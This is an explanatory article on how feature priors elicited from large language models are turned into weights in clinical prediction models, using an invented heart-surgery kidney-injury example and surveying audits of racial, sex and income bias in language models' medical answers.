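# Bias and domain knowledge in medical predictions that use feature priors from language models

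## What a feature prior is and what bias means here

A clinical prediction model is an equation or computer program that estimates a patient's risk of a health outcome from recorded facts about that patient. These facts, such as age, sex or a blood-test result, are called features. Researchers normally use past patients' records to estimate how much each feature should count. Since 2022, some have also asked a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, how much each feature should count, and used the answers to guide the prediction model when they have few patient records. The answers may supply medical knowledge that a small set of records lacks, but they may also carry over whatever the training text contained about race, sex and age.

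Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 heart-surgery patients, 20 of whom developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the days after the operation. The hospital wants to predict which future patients will develop it, using their age, sex, race and a few laboratory values such as creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the records, 16 of the 80 White patients and 4 of the 20 Black patients developed the injury, which is one in five in both groups.

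The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real study. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) used a language model's answers to help predict the rise in creatinine that marks kidney injury after heart surgery. Their groups had 163 to 265 patients, and in one test they cut the training data to 100 patients.

### Why 100 patients are too few

The usual tool for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

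ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, α is a constant and the x's are the features. Each β is the coefficient that sets the direction and size of one feature's effect. A coefficient of zero means no effect, and one of 0.69 doubles the odds.

If race is the only feature, 4 injuries among 20 Black patients and 16 among 80 White patients give a coefficient of exactly zero for being Black. If two more Black patients had developed the injury, the coefficient would have been 0.54, which puts their odds 71% above those of White patients. With two fewer, it would have been −0.81, which puts their odds at less than half those of White patients. A difference of two patients in a group of 20 is ordinary chance variation, so the same hospital could have concluded in a different year that Black patients face an unusually high or unusually low risk.

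The instability also affects individual predictions. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 samples of 100 people, with one feature that predicted the outcome and ten that did not. They fitted a model to each sample and applied all 1,000 models to the same person, whose true risk was about 50%. The models' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%.

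An old rule of thumb for sample size, described in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, requires ten cases of the outcome per coefficient, so the hospital's 20 injuries would support two coefficients. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a kidney-injury model for intensive care needs at least 511 patients for nine features, or 795 if ethnicity is added. Even with 795 patients, the 95% uncertainty interval around a patient's estimated risk would be 13 percentage points wide on average for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the data.

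### Shrinkage, priors and where the priors come from

Models trained on few patients tend to overfit. They fit chance patterns in the sample, and their predictions for new patients are too extreme. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards a chosen value, usually zero. The simplest version multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. For example, a factor of 0.8 turns a coefficient of 0.54 into 0.43.

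Shrinkage works on average, but with little data it is hard to know how much to apply. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) estimated the shrinkage factor for a blood-pressure model from 100 patients. Their best estimate was 0.82, with a 95% range from 0.52, which would roughly halve the coefficients, to 1.27, which would enlarge them.

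A prior is a belief about a coefficient, stated before anyone looks at the patient data. It is usually a bell curve whose centre is the best guess and whose width is the uncertainty about that guess. Shrinkage towards zero amounts to a prior centred on zero for every feature. A feature prior can have a different centre for each feature, so it might be centred well above zero for creatinine and at zero for shoe size. The fitted coefficient then falls roughly between the prior's centre and the value the data alone would give, and it is closer to the centre when the prior is narrow or there are few patients.

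Doctors could supply such priors, but collecting them is slow. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of treatments for a severe form of Crohn's disease, enlisted 11 UK specialists, who received a questionnaire and a training video before a face-to-face workshop. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes a two-day meeting, with two statistical facilitators, for a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a childhood disease of muscle and skin. The experts practised by guessing the share of black blocks in a jar, then sought agreement on two quantities. By comparison, the kidney data of Skinner and colleagues had more than a thousand features. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* reports that the few available specialists in these diseases already face repeated rounds of questions.

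In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) proposed asking a language model instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the name and a short description of each feature, asked whether the feature was important for the prediction, and dropped the features that scored low. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked language models for the centre and width of a bell curve for every coefficient.

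One of the 2022 experiments shows that a feature prior is a guess about a subject in general, which can be wrong for a particular dataset. Choi and colleagues mixed columns from a census dataset into a breast cancer dataset as decoys and checked whether GPT-3 would reject them. It rejected most but marked gender and age as important. That was a sensible guess about breast cancer in general, but these columns described other people and had no bearing on the cancer patients, which only the data could have revealed. Choi and colleagues also warned that researchers must screen a language model's output about sensitive attributes before using it.

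### Steering an equation or predicting directly

Asking a language model for priors differs from a more familiar use in medicine, where the model reads a patient's record and makes the prediction itself. *LLM4CKD* (2026) tests language models this way on chronic kidney disease. A language model has no coefficients to inspect, so the researchers trained a conventional model on the same data to approximate which features mattered. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), a language model estimated how long lung cancer patients would live. In one group of 1,562 patients, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.17 years for a conventional survival model.

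A language model can produce a feature prior from the feature names and a description of the task, without any patient data. Every prediction then comes from a small equation whose coefficients anyone can read. Enough patient data can move a coefficient away from a bad prior.

A language model's direct predictions can also reflect different priors from those elicited from it. Capstick and colleagues reconstructed the priors that language models appeared to apply when predicting directly, and found them less informative than the priors elicited from the same models. The elicited priors also led to more accurate predictions. Racial bias found in an audit of a language model's direct predictions is therefore a reason to examine its feature priors, but only indirect evidence about them.

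### Three meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is the difference between an estimate's average value, over many hypothetical samples, and the true value. It is not in itself a measure of fairness, and shrinkage adds it by design.

Suppose the true coefficient for race is zero. An estimate from the hospital's 100 patients alone would be right on average but very noisy, with an expected squared error of about 0.39. If a language model proposes 0.69, a doubling of the odds for Black patients, and the hospital gives this prior and its own data equal weight, the estimate averages 0.35. The equation then typically puts Black patients' odds about 40% too high. Yet the expected squared error falls to about 0.22, because halving the weight on the data cuts the estimate's variance to a quarter. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that an informative prior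 beats having none when the variance it removes exceeds the square of the bias it adds.

So by the usual measure, a false belief about Black patients has improved the estimate. But that measure doesn't account for the direction of the error. Noise makes the coefficient too high at some hospitals and too low at others, while a shared prior pushes it the same way at every hospital that uses it.

Social bias is a systematic error, or an unjustified difference in treatment, that disadvantages a group of people. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) cites a US programme that offered extra care to patients with high risk scores. The scores used past health spending as a proxy for health need. Health spending is lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

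Group disparity is a difference between groups in a model's errors, whatever its cause. Keeling gives an example that involves no prejudice. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, has a stronger link with stroke in women over 55 than in younger women. A model that learns mostly from younger women will predict stroke less accurately in older women.

The inflated race coefficient in the kidney case is a statistical bias, and it would probably produce a group disparity. Whether it is also a social bias depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the score exaggerates Black patients' risk, the hospital could monitor them more closely or withhold an operation they need.

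### Errors by group

Most papers on these methods report a single average error, which can fall even as the error for one group rises. Suppose that without a prior, the hospital's equation misses the true risk by an average of 10 percentage points in both groups. A prior that is right about creatinine and wrong about race might lower the error to 6 points for the 80 White patients and raise it to 14 for the 20 Black patients. The overall average would still fall from 10 to 7.6 points.

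Real results also differ by group, though the evidence is thin. Skinner and colleagues fitted separate models for five groups: patients over 80, female smokers, Black men, people with liver disease and people with weakened immune systems. With the first of two statistical methods, spike-and-slab, their recommended prior lowered the error in all five groups, by 5% on average. With the second, spike-and-slab lasso, it lowered the error in four groups and raised it by about 3% in patients with liver disease. Those four reductions were smaller than their standard errors, but the increase was about three times its standard error.

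A cruder prior did more damage. When the researchers had the language model directly state each feature's probability of belonging in the equation, the error under spike-and-slab rose by 6% in patients over 80 and by 49% in Black men. Under the second method, the same kind of prior slightly lowered the error for Black men, so the harm depended heavily on how the method used the prior. Each group had its own equation, so these results show that a prior's value varies between groups, not that one shared equation fails Black patients.

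Two measures make such disparities visible. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of 100 patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 should develop the injury. The missed-case rate is the share of patients with the injury whom the model failed to flag as high-risk. Here is how both might look in the kidney case:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
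| Patients | 80 | 20 |
| Injuries the model predicted | 16 | 2 |
| Injuries that occurred | 16 | 4 |
| Injured patients the model flagged | 12 | 2 |
| Missed-case rate | 4 of 16 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The model's predicted total of injuries matches the observed total for White patients but is half the observed total for Black patients, and the model misses injured Black patients at twice the rate of injured White patients.

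Matching totals are only a first check. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, totals matched for both Black and White patients, but calibration errors along the range of risk were somewhat larger for Black patients. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* found that an intensive-care model had a calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and a gap of 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race.

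Missed-case rates are unstable in small groups. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* tested a model meant to identify patients whom a drug would not help. Among those patients, the model missed 9 of 19 men (47%) and 2 of 6 women (33%). If it had missed one more woman, the rate for women would have been 50%, higher than the rate for men. Similarly, a hospital with four injured Black patients can hardly measure whether a model misses them more often than other injured patients.

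### The two questions

According to Keeling, bias in medical algorithms is usually attributed to patient data that leave out or misrepresent some groups. Feature priors from language models could also add social bias that the patient data did not contain, because text unrelated to medicine can shape the models' output. To test this directly, researchers could fit the same equation to the same patients with and without the prior, then compare calibration and missed cases for each group.

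The other question is whether the quality of the priors varies between medical fields. It does vary between subjects. Zou and Liu collected priors for 18 prediction problems from public datasets, on topics such as concrete strength, bike hire and air quality, and gave each model 20 training examples. Compared with the best conventional prior, the language model's prior helped on six problems, hurt on four and made little difference on the other eight. Quality may also vary between medical fields, because much more has been written about kidney injury after heart surgery than about many rare diseases. The two questions may also interact. If a language model's training text contained little about a disease, the model could base its priors on general associations with race or sex instead, though none of these experiments tested for that.

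## How a language model's answers become weights on clinical features

A language model might answer that creatinine matters a great deal for predicting kidney injury and that race matters a little. To use that answer in a regression, a researcher has to turn it into a number. In published methods, the number specifies one of five things: whether a feature stays in the data, how much to shrink its coefficient, how likely the feature is to enter the equation, what value its coefficient should have, or how large that coefficient should be compared with the others.

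The same answer about race can therefore change patients' predicted risks in quite different ways. Most experiments with these methods report overall accuracy and do not trace a single demographic feature through the calculation. The examples about race below apply the published formulas to the invented hospital with 100 heart-surgery patients. The scores are also invented, so the examples show what a formula would do with a given answer, not what any language model has answered.

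### Keeping or dropping a feature

The simplest method uses the answer as a filter. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, asked language models for an importance score between 0 and 1 for each feature, along with the reasoning behind it. The prompt named one feature, such as blood pressure, and one outcome, such as heart failure, and contained no patient data. The researchers then trained an ordinary prediction model on the top-scoring features alone:

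keep feature j if its score s_j is among the k highest

In one comparison, Jeong and colleagues kept 30% of the features, and GPT-4's choices performed about as well as those of standard methods that select features from the patient data. The earlier filter by Choi and colleagues used the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the answers "yes" and "no". Jeong and colleagues instead used the score that the model writes, because companies often hide those probabilities.

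Suppose the kidney hospital keeps three features out of ten. If race scores 0.3 and three laboratory values score higher, the hospital drops race. Its coefficient is then zero, and adding more patients can't change that. If race scores 0.8 instead, it may replace diabetes, which then has no influence on the prediction. Dropping a feature is like giving its coefficient a bell-curve prior with zero width, centred on zero. The remaining features have no prior, so the patient data alone determine their coefficients.

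A filter also doesn't account for proxies. If a hospital drops race but keeps postcode, its equation may still give Black and White patients different risks.

Because each prompt mentions only one feature, Jeong and colleagues suggest that the score reflects how informative the feature is by itself. A regression needs a measure of how much the feature adds to the others. For example, race might be associated with kidney injury only because diabetes and high blood pressure are more common in one group. A language model could then reasonably give race a high score, even though race would add nothing to a regression that already included both conditions.

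Two other versions of the method partly address this. In one, the language model ranks all the features in a single answer. In the other, it picks one feature at a time, and after each pick the prompt shows how well the equation now performs in cross-validation, which means fitting it to some of the patients and testing it on the rest. Only the second version lets the patient data influence the language model's choices.

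### Lighter and heavier penalties

A filter can only keep or drop a feature. A penalty can do something in between. The lasso, a widely used form of shrinkage, looks for coefficients that fit the data well but charges a price for their size:

minimise ½ · (average squared error) + λ · (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

The lasso penalizes coefficients according to their size, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This shrinks every coefficient towards zero, and a coefficient becomes exactly zero if its feature doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. The ordinary lasso applies the same penalty to every feature. In *LLM-Lasso*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to set a different penalty for each one.

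The researchers asked the language model for the penalty directly, on a scale from 0.1 for a highly predictive feature to 1 for a feature of minor importance. In one example prompt, they described 161 samples from cancer patients, with measurements of 1,592 genes, and instructed the model to rely on established evidence or a strong biological rationale and to expect most genes to score close to 1. They could also add passages from a medical knowledge base to the prompt. The penalties would then depend on those passages as well as on the model's training text.

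The penalty is the inverse of an importance score, and the method is easier to follow in that form. Skinner and colleagues write the price of feature j as

λ · w_j^(−η) · |β_j|

where w_j is the importance score and η is the trust parameter. When η is zero, the scores have no effect and every feature pays λ. As η rises, the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring features widens.

The arithmetic is simple if the features are uncorrelated and standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The lasso then takes the estimate that the data alone would give, moves it towards zero by the amount of the penalty, and stops if it reaches zero. Take an unpenalised estimate of 0.30, with λ = 0.2 and η = 1. A feature with a score of 1 has a penalty of 0.2, which leaves a coefficient of 0.10. A feature with a score of 5 has a penalty of 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, which leaves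 0.26. Other combinations work the same way:

| Unpenalised estimate | Score | Coefficient if η = 0 | Coefficient if η = 1 | Coefficient if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| −0.30 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.29 |

The last row shows that the score has no direction. A high score for race, such as 5, lets the prediction model keep more of whatever pattern the records contain, whether that pattern raises or lowers Black patients' predicted risk. If one hospital's records showed by chance that Black patients were at higher risk, and another's that they were at lower risk, a high score would preserve both findings.

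A light penalty also preserves errors in the records. If doctors at the hospital had overlooked kidney injury more often in Black patients, the data would show a falsely low risk for them, and a high score for race would carry most of that error into the equation. A low score would shrink the error, but it would shrink a real difference between the groups just as much.

Zhang and colleagues choose η by cross-validation, trying whole numbers from zero upwards and keeping the one whose equation best predicts the patients left out of the fitting. Because zero is among the options, they say the method is guaranteed to do no worse than the ordinary lasso. The guarantee covers only the cross-validation error, which can differ from the error in new patients.

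### The probability of entering the equation

Skinner and colleagues use importance scores in a method called spike-and-slab regression. It treats each coefficient as having two possible states. Either the coefficient is exactly zero (the spike), or it comes from a wide bell curve centred on zero (the slab). Before seeing the data, the analyst states a probability that each feature belongs in the equation. The usual choice is the same probability for every feature. The language model's scores change it to

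θ_j = s · w_j^η / mean(w^η)

Here θ_j is the probability for feature j, s is the baseline probability, w_j is a whole-number score from 1 to 5, and the mean is taken over all the features. As in the lasso, setting the trust parameter η to zero removes the scores' influence, so every feature gets the probability s.

Suppose the kidney hospital has five features, a baseline of 0.2 and η = 1. The table compares the probabilities when race has a score of 1 with those when it has a score of 5:

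| Feature | Score | Probability if race scores 1 | Probability if race scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 5 | 36% | 28% |
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 29% | 22% |
| Age | 3 | 21% | 17% |
| Sex | 1 | 7% | 6% |
| Race | 1 or 5 | 7% | 28% |

The average probability always equals the baseline, so a higher score for race lowers the probability of every other feature, including creatinine.

The patient data then update these figures. If the records triple the odds that race belongs in the equation, its probability rises from 7% to 19% with a score of 1, and from 28% to 54% with a score of 5. Skinner and colleagues count a feature as selected once its probability passes 50%, so in this example the selection of race would depend on the language model's score. In their data, a score of 4 for blood transfusion during surgery helped to raise its final probability from 2.5% to 60%.

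They chose a five-point scale because asking directly for probabilities makes the language model estimate both which features matter and how many of them do. They prompt the model to answer as an intensive-care clinician and biostatistician and to give a short reason with every score. A score of 1 means little or no evidence of a link with kidney injury, 3 means an established risk factor, and 5 means a direct early sign of kidney failure.

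The prompt also limits measurements from the first 12 hours after surgery to a score of 3, because abnormal values are common then and often temporary. A feature that counts how often staff ordered a test should normally score 1 or 2, because it reflects the staff's suspicions rather than the patient's physiology. The published prompt has no comparable rule for race or sex, although the data include demographic information. It therefore leaves the language model to classify race as an established risk factor, an indirect link or neither.

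The prior on the trust parameter η puts half of its probability on zero and spreads the other half evenly over a set of positive values, typically ten. The probability shifts towards larger values of η if high-scoring features prove useful in the patient data, and back towards zero if they don't.

### A best guess for each coefficient

Unlike any of the scores described so far, a coefficient prior can encode the claim that Black patients are at higher risk than White patients, because its centre can be above or below zero.

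Capstick and colleagues request priors of this kind in their method, AutoElicit, and Zou and Liu published the exact wording of a similar request. Zou and Liu tell the language model that it is an expert statistician who does not see the dataset. They then describe the dataset and ask for a bell curve for each coefficient that reflects the model's "best guess of sign and magnitude", with a one-sentence rationale. A program reads the two numbers that define each curve and ignores the rationale.

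For a bell-curve prior, the fitted coefficient is approximately a weighted average:

β = (μ/σ² + b/v) / (1/σ² + 1/v)

Here μ and σ are the centre and width from the language model, b is the estimate from the patient data alone, and v is the variance of that estimate.

Take again a proposed race coefficient of 0.69 at the kidney hospital, where the records alone give zero with a variance of about 0.39. The width determines how much of the proposal reaches the predictions:

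| Width of the prior (σ) | Fitted coefficient | Black patients' odds compared with White patients' |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 21% higher |
| 0.625 | 0.35 | 41% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 87% higher |

An overconfident language model can thus do more damage than one that makes the same wrong guess with a wide margin.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence on how well language models choose these widths in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for priors for a model of coronary artery disease. One of the six features was sex, which the prompt coded as 1 for male and 0 for female, so its prior had to describe how men's risk compares with women's. The prompt also required at least two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one more cautious, with a justification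 for each number and a percentage for the language model's confidence in each set.

All three language models assigned men a higher risk, in agreement with the patient data. But their moderately informative priors underestimated the difference between men and women and were too narrow. Riegler and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prior matches the estimate from the data and grows when the prior gives little probability to values that the data support. Gemini's moderate prior for sex had a divergence of 18.0, the highest for any feature and any model, compared with 2.05 for its cautious prior. ChatGPT's and Claude's cautious priors for sex also fitted the data better than their moderate ones, yet all three models' stated confidence was higher for the moderate set, at 60% to 65%.

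A coefficient prior need not have a direction. ChatGPT and Gemini centred their cautious priors on zero, which discarded the correct information about men and women in their moderate priors. Claude centred its cautious priors away from zero, and they still covered the data well.

Units create another difficulty. Zou and Liu tell the language model that every feature is standardised, so each coefficient describes the effect of one standard deviation. That is natural for creatinine but awkward for race, because the same coefficient implies a larger effect for a smaller group. If 20% of a hospital's patients are Black, one standard deviation of the yes-or-no feature "Black" is 0.4, but if 2% are Black, it is 0.14. Suppose a language model proposes a standardised coefficient of 0.3 without knowing these shares. That would make Black patients' odds about twice those of other patients at the first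 hospital and more than eight times as high at the second. A prompt that leaves yes-or-no features in their original units, as the heart disease prompt does for sex, avoids the problem.

Researchers can also obtain a coefficient prior without asking the language model for a number. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* presents LoID, a method that compares the probabilities a language model assigns to wording that describes a feature's effect as positive or as negative. In *Automated prior elicitation from large language models for Bayesian logistic regression*, Gouk and Gao (2024) have the language model generate and label artificial cases, then build the prior from the pattern of labels.

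Artificial patients can introduce an assumption about race into the prior even if no prompt mentions race. Suppose the language model generates two patients who differ only in race, and assigns the Black patient a 30% chance of kidney injury and the White patient a 20% chance. These figures imply a race coefficient of 0.54, but neither the coefficient nor a reason for it appears in the model's output. Labelling patients is also much closer to making direct predictions than to answering a question about coefficients. An audit that finds racial bias in a language model's direct predictions is therefore stronger evidence about this type of prior than about the priors in AutoElicit.

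### Matching the proportions

The fifth method, LAAT, influences the prediction model while it trains on patient data. Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025) present it in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*. They describe the task and the features to a language model, tell it to reason step by step, and ask for a whole-number score from −10 to 10 for each feature. A second language model extracts the scores from the written answer. They repeat the scoring five times and average the results.

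Training then minimises the average, over all patients, of

prediction error + γ · (mean squared difference between a/‖a‖ and s/‖s‖)

Here, s is the list of scores, and a is the list of the prediction model's attributions, which measure how much a patient's predicted risk would change if each feature changed slightly. Dividing each list by its magnitude, ‖s‖ or ‖a‖, leaves only the proportions and the signs. The trust parameter γ sets how much matching the scores matters, and Vukadin and colleagues fixed it at 100.

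For logistic regression, the attribution of feature j is p(1 − p)β_j, where p is the patient's predicted risk. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for all of a patient's features, so dividing the attribution vector by its length cancels it and leaves the coefficient vector divided by its own length. LAAT therefore steers the coefficients' signs and relative sizes, and leaves their overall scale to the patient data. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 have the same effect as scores of 4, 2 and 1.

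Suppose the scores are 8 for creatinine, 4 for age and 2 for being Black, and the kidney hospital's records alone would give coefficients of 0.8, 0.4 and zero. The creatinine and age coefficients are already in the same ratio as their scores, so nearly all of the mismatch comes from race. With γ at 100, the mismatch adds about 1.6 to the quantity that training minimises, while an equation that gave every patient a 20% risk would have a prediction error of about 0.5. Training would therefore move the race coefficient most of the way to the value that fits the scores. If creatinine stayed at 0.8, that value would be 0.2, which would raise Black patients' odds by 22%.

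More patients would not weaken this pull, because both parts of the formula are averages over patients and their balance is the same with 100 patients as with 10,000. The pull of a bell-curve prior does weaken as patients are added. With a width of 0.2, that prior gave Black patients 87% higher odds at the kidney hospital. If the hospital had 10,000 patients and the records still showed no difference between the groups, the figure would fall to about 6%. A user of LAAT can lower γ as the data grow, but the formula does not do so automatically.

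### Direction, categories and trust

The table compares the five methods on the points that matter most for demographic features.

| Use of the answer | Answer requested | Can it state a direction? | What gets its own answer | What sets the trust parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (Jeong and colleagues) | Score from 0 to 1 | No | Each named feature | The user, who decides how many features to keep |
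| Penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | Penalty from 0.1 to 1 | No | Each listed feature | Cross-validation |
| Inclusion probability (Skinner and colleagues) | Score from 1 to 5 | No | Each listed feature | The patient data, starting with a 50% chance of zero trust |
| Coefficient prior (Riegler and colleagues) | Centre and width | Yes, unless the centre is zero | Each coefficient | The language model, through the width |
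| Attribution matching (Vukadin and colleagues) | Score from −10 to 10 | Yes | Each category | The researchers, who fixed it at 100 |

A signed prior encodes whether a group is at higher or lower risk, while an unsigned prior encodes only that group membership matters. A wrong signed prior pushes predictions in the same direction at every hospital. If an unsigned prior overrates race, the direction of the error depends on each hospital's records. These errors may partly cancel across hospitals when they come from chance, but not when all the hospitals underdiagnose kidney injury in Black patients.

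A signed prior also needs a separate statement about each category of a feature. A language model can rate the importance of ethnicity as a whole, but not whether ethnicity raises risk, because ethnicity does not go up or down. Vukadin and colleagues therefore split every categorical feature into yes-or-no features, one per category, and describe each of them to the language model. Many regressions instead leave out one category as a reference. A coefficient prior for Black patients then depends on whether the reference group is White patients or another group, so the language model may answer wrongly if the prompt does not name the reference group.

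With separate scores, anyone can read what the language model proposed for each ethnic group, but there are also more opportunities for error. In *Incorporating LLM Priors into Tabular Learners*, Zhu, Stanivuk and colleagues had language models rank the categories of a feature, then fitted a logistic regression that preserves the ranking. If a hospital used this method for ethnicity, its patient data could change the distances between the groups but not their order.

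A single score for the whole feature avoids ranking the groups, but it treats them all alike. If ethnicity has a high score, the lasso can apply the same light penalty to every group's coefficient. This is riskiest for the smallest groups, because their estimates are the noisiest and would benefit most from shrinkage. A low score leads to a heavier penalty, which also suppresses a real difference that affects only one group.

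The trust parameter, η, can fail to protect against a wrong score for race, because in the penalty, inclusion-probability and attribution-matching methods it controls the influence of all the scores together. If a language model scores the laboratory values well, cross-validation favours a high η, which also increases the influence of the score for race, whether or not that score is accurate.

The patient data may also contain too little information to reveal the error. If the kidney hospital used five-fold cross-validation, each test group would have 20 patients. On average, four would be Black, and fewer than one of those four would have kidney injury. The choice of η would depend mostly on how well the scores worked for White patients.

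Coefficient priors avoid this link between features because each prior has its own width. A hospital could accept a narrow prior for creatinine and widen the one for race by hand. If the language model sets the widths instead, the protection depends on whether it sets wide priors where its estimates are unreliable. In the heart disease test, all three models' preferred priors for sex were too narrow.

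## The case that these priors bring social bias into predictions

A formula that turns a language model's answers into coefficients will do the same with a prejudiced answer as with a sound one. The case that feature priors bring social bias into medical predictions rests on four claims:

1. Language models hold skewed beliefs about groups of people and their diseases.
2. They express those beliefs when a researcher asks them to score features.
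3. The scores change the coefficients of the fitted equation.
4. The changed coefficients harm a group of patients.

If all four are true, the harm would occur where it is hardest to detect. A hospital with few Black patients would get most of its estimate for them from the language model, but the resulting equation would look like an ordinary one fitted to local patients.

The evidence is uneven. Many audits support the first claim and simple arithmetic supports the third, but hardly anyone has tested the other two.

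### Beliefs about who gets ill

A coefficient for race describes how risk differs between two patients of different races whose other recorded features are all the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models almost the same question in an audit titled *Same child, different risk*. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity.

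The researchers put the question to seven chatbots on six topics, including diet, sleep and family history. One version of each question described healthy children, and another gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep. They asked each question three times and counted the majority answer. Including a few general questions about obesity, they collected 1,638 answers. The table shows on how many of the six topics each chatbot picked the child from the named group when both children had the risk factor.

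| Model | Black child over White child | Hispanic child over White child | Low-income child over high-income child |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 6 | 6 | 6 |

These answers have some basis, since obesity in the United States is more common among Black and Hispanic children than among White children. But the question specified equal diet, income and surroundings, and differences in these may account for much of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models link race directly to disease. The models may instead have ignored the words "all other conditions are equal" and repeated the population figures. Either way, the answer would be a poor guide to the coefficient for race in an equation that already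 includes diet and income, because it would count their effects twice.

The reviewers found no stigmatising language in any of the seven chatbots' answers to the general questions, so reading those answers would not have revealed this pattern. Some of the chatbots' risk comparisons were also unstable. Giving both children the same risk factor should not change which of them is at higher risk, but it changed the answer in 24% of the comparisons between Black and White children and in 48% of those between boys and girls.

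Language models can apply sex stereotypes to whole branches of medicine. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex had no bearing on the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and forced four models from 2024 and 2025 to guess it. All four labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. Forcing a guess exaggerates the association, however, because a model that estimated that 55% of rheumatology patients were women could reasonably answer "female" every time.

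In another experiment, the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the researchers don't describe comparing two lists for the same sex. The lists also differed more when the researchers raised the setting that makes a model's answers more random.

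Patients invented by a language model show more directly which groups it associates with a disease, because researchers can compare them with national statistics. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, had three Chinese models write 8,289 usable teaching cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B. Men made up 79% of the blood-pressure patients invented by one model, Ernie, compared with 42% of real patients in China. The models also differed from each other. In the diabetes cases, 84% of Ernie's patients and 15% of those invented by another model, Qwen, had little education, compared with 46% of real patients.

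Errors of this size would matter in a prior. Suppose a researcher combined Ernie's blood-pressure cases with a realistic sample of healthy people and calculated a coefficient for being male. The odds that a patient is male are 3.8 in Ernie's cases and 0.74 in reality, so the coefficient would be too high by 1.64, which multiplies men's odds of high blood pressure by about five. However, teaching cases are not meant to represent prevalence, and Ernie may default to male patients unless the prompt specifies otherwise.

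### Decisions about who gets care

Other audits test what care language models recommend for patients. They give less direct evidence about feature priors, because a model could estimate everyone's risk correctly and still recommend different care for different social groups.

In the largest of them, *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models directed patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care or invasive procedures more often than clinical reasoning supported.

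Some of the same researchers found a related pattern in digestive disease. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 cases in 34 versions each and asked ten models four questions about each version, which gave 136,000 answers. The clearest differences concerned mental health. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 49% higher for low-income patients and 63% higher for Black unhoused patients than when the case did not describe the patient's background.

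The Chinese models showed smaller differences in care. Liu and colleagues found that these models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones, and 1.1 points more often for ethnic minorities than for Han patients.

The skew can run in a direction that people don't expect. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, made a GPT-5 model choose which of two patients would get a scarce service, such as a fast appointment with a specialist. They ran 30,618 comparisons in October 2025 and told the model each time that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. A Black patient had a 66% chance of being selected over an otherwise identical White patient, and an Indigenous patient had an 81% chance. A patient in a high-status job had a 31% chance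 against one in hourly or service work, and a 90-year-old had a 41% chance against a 60-year-old.

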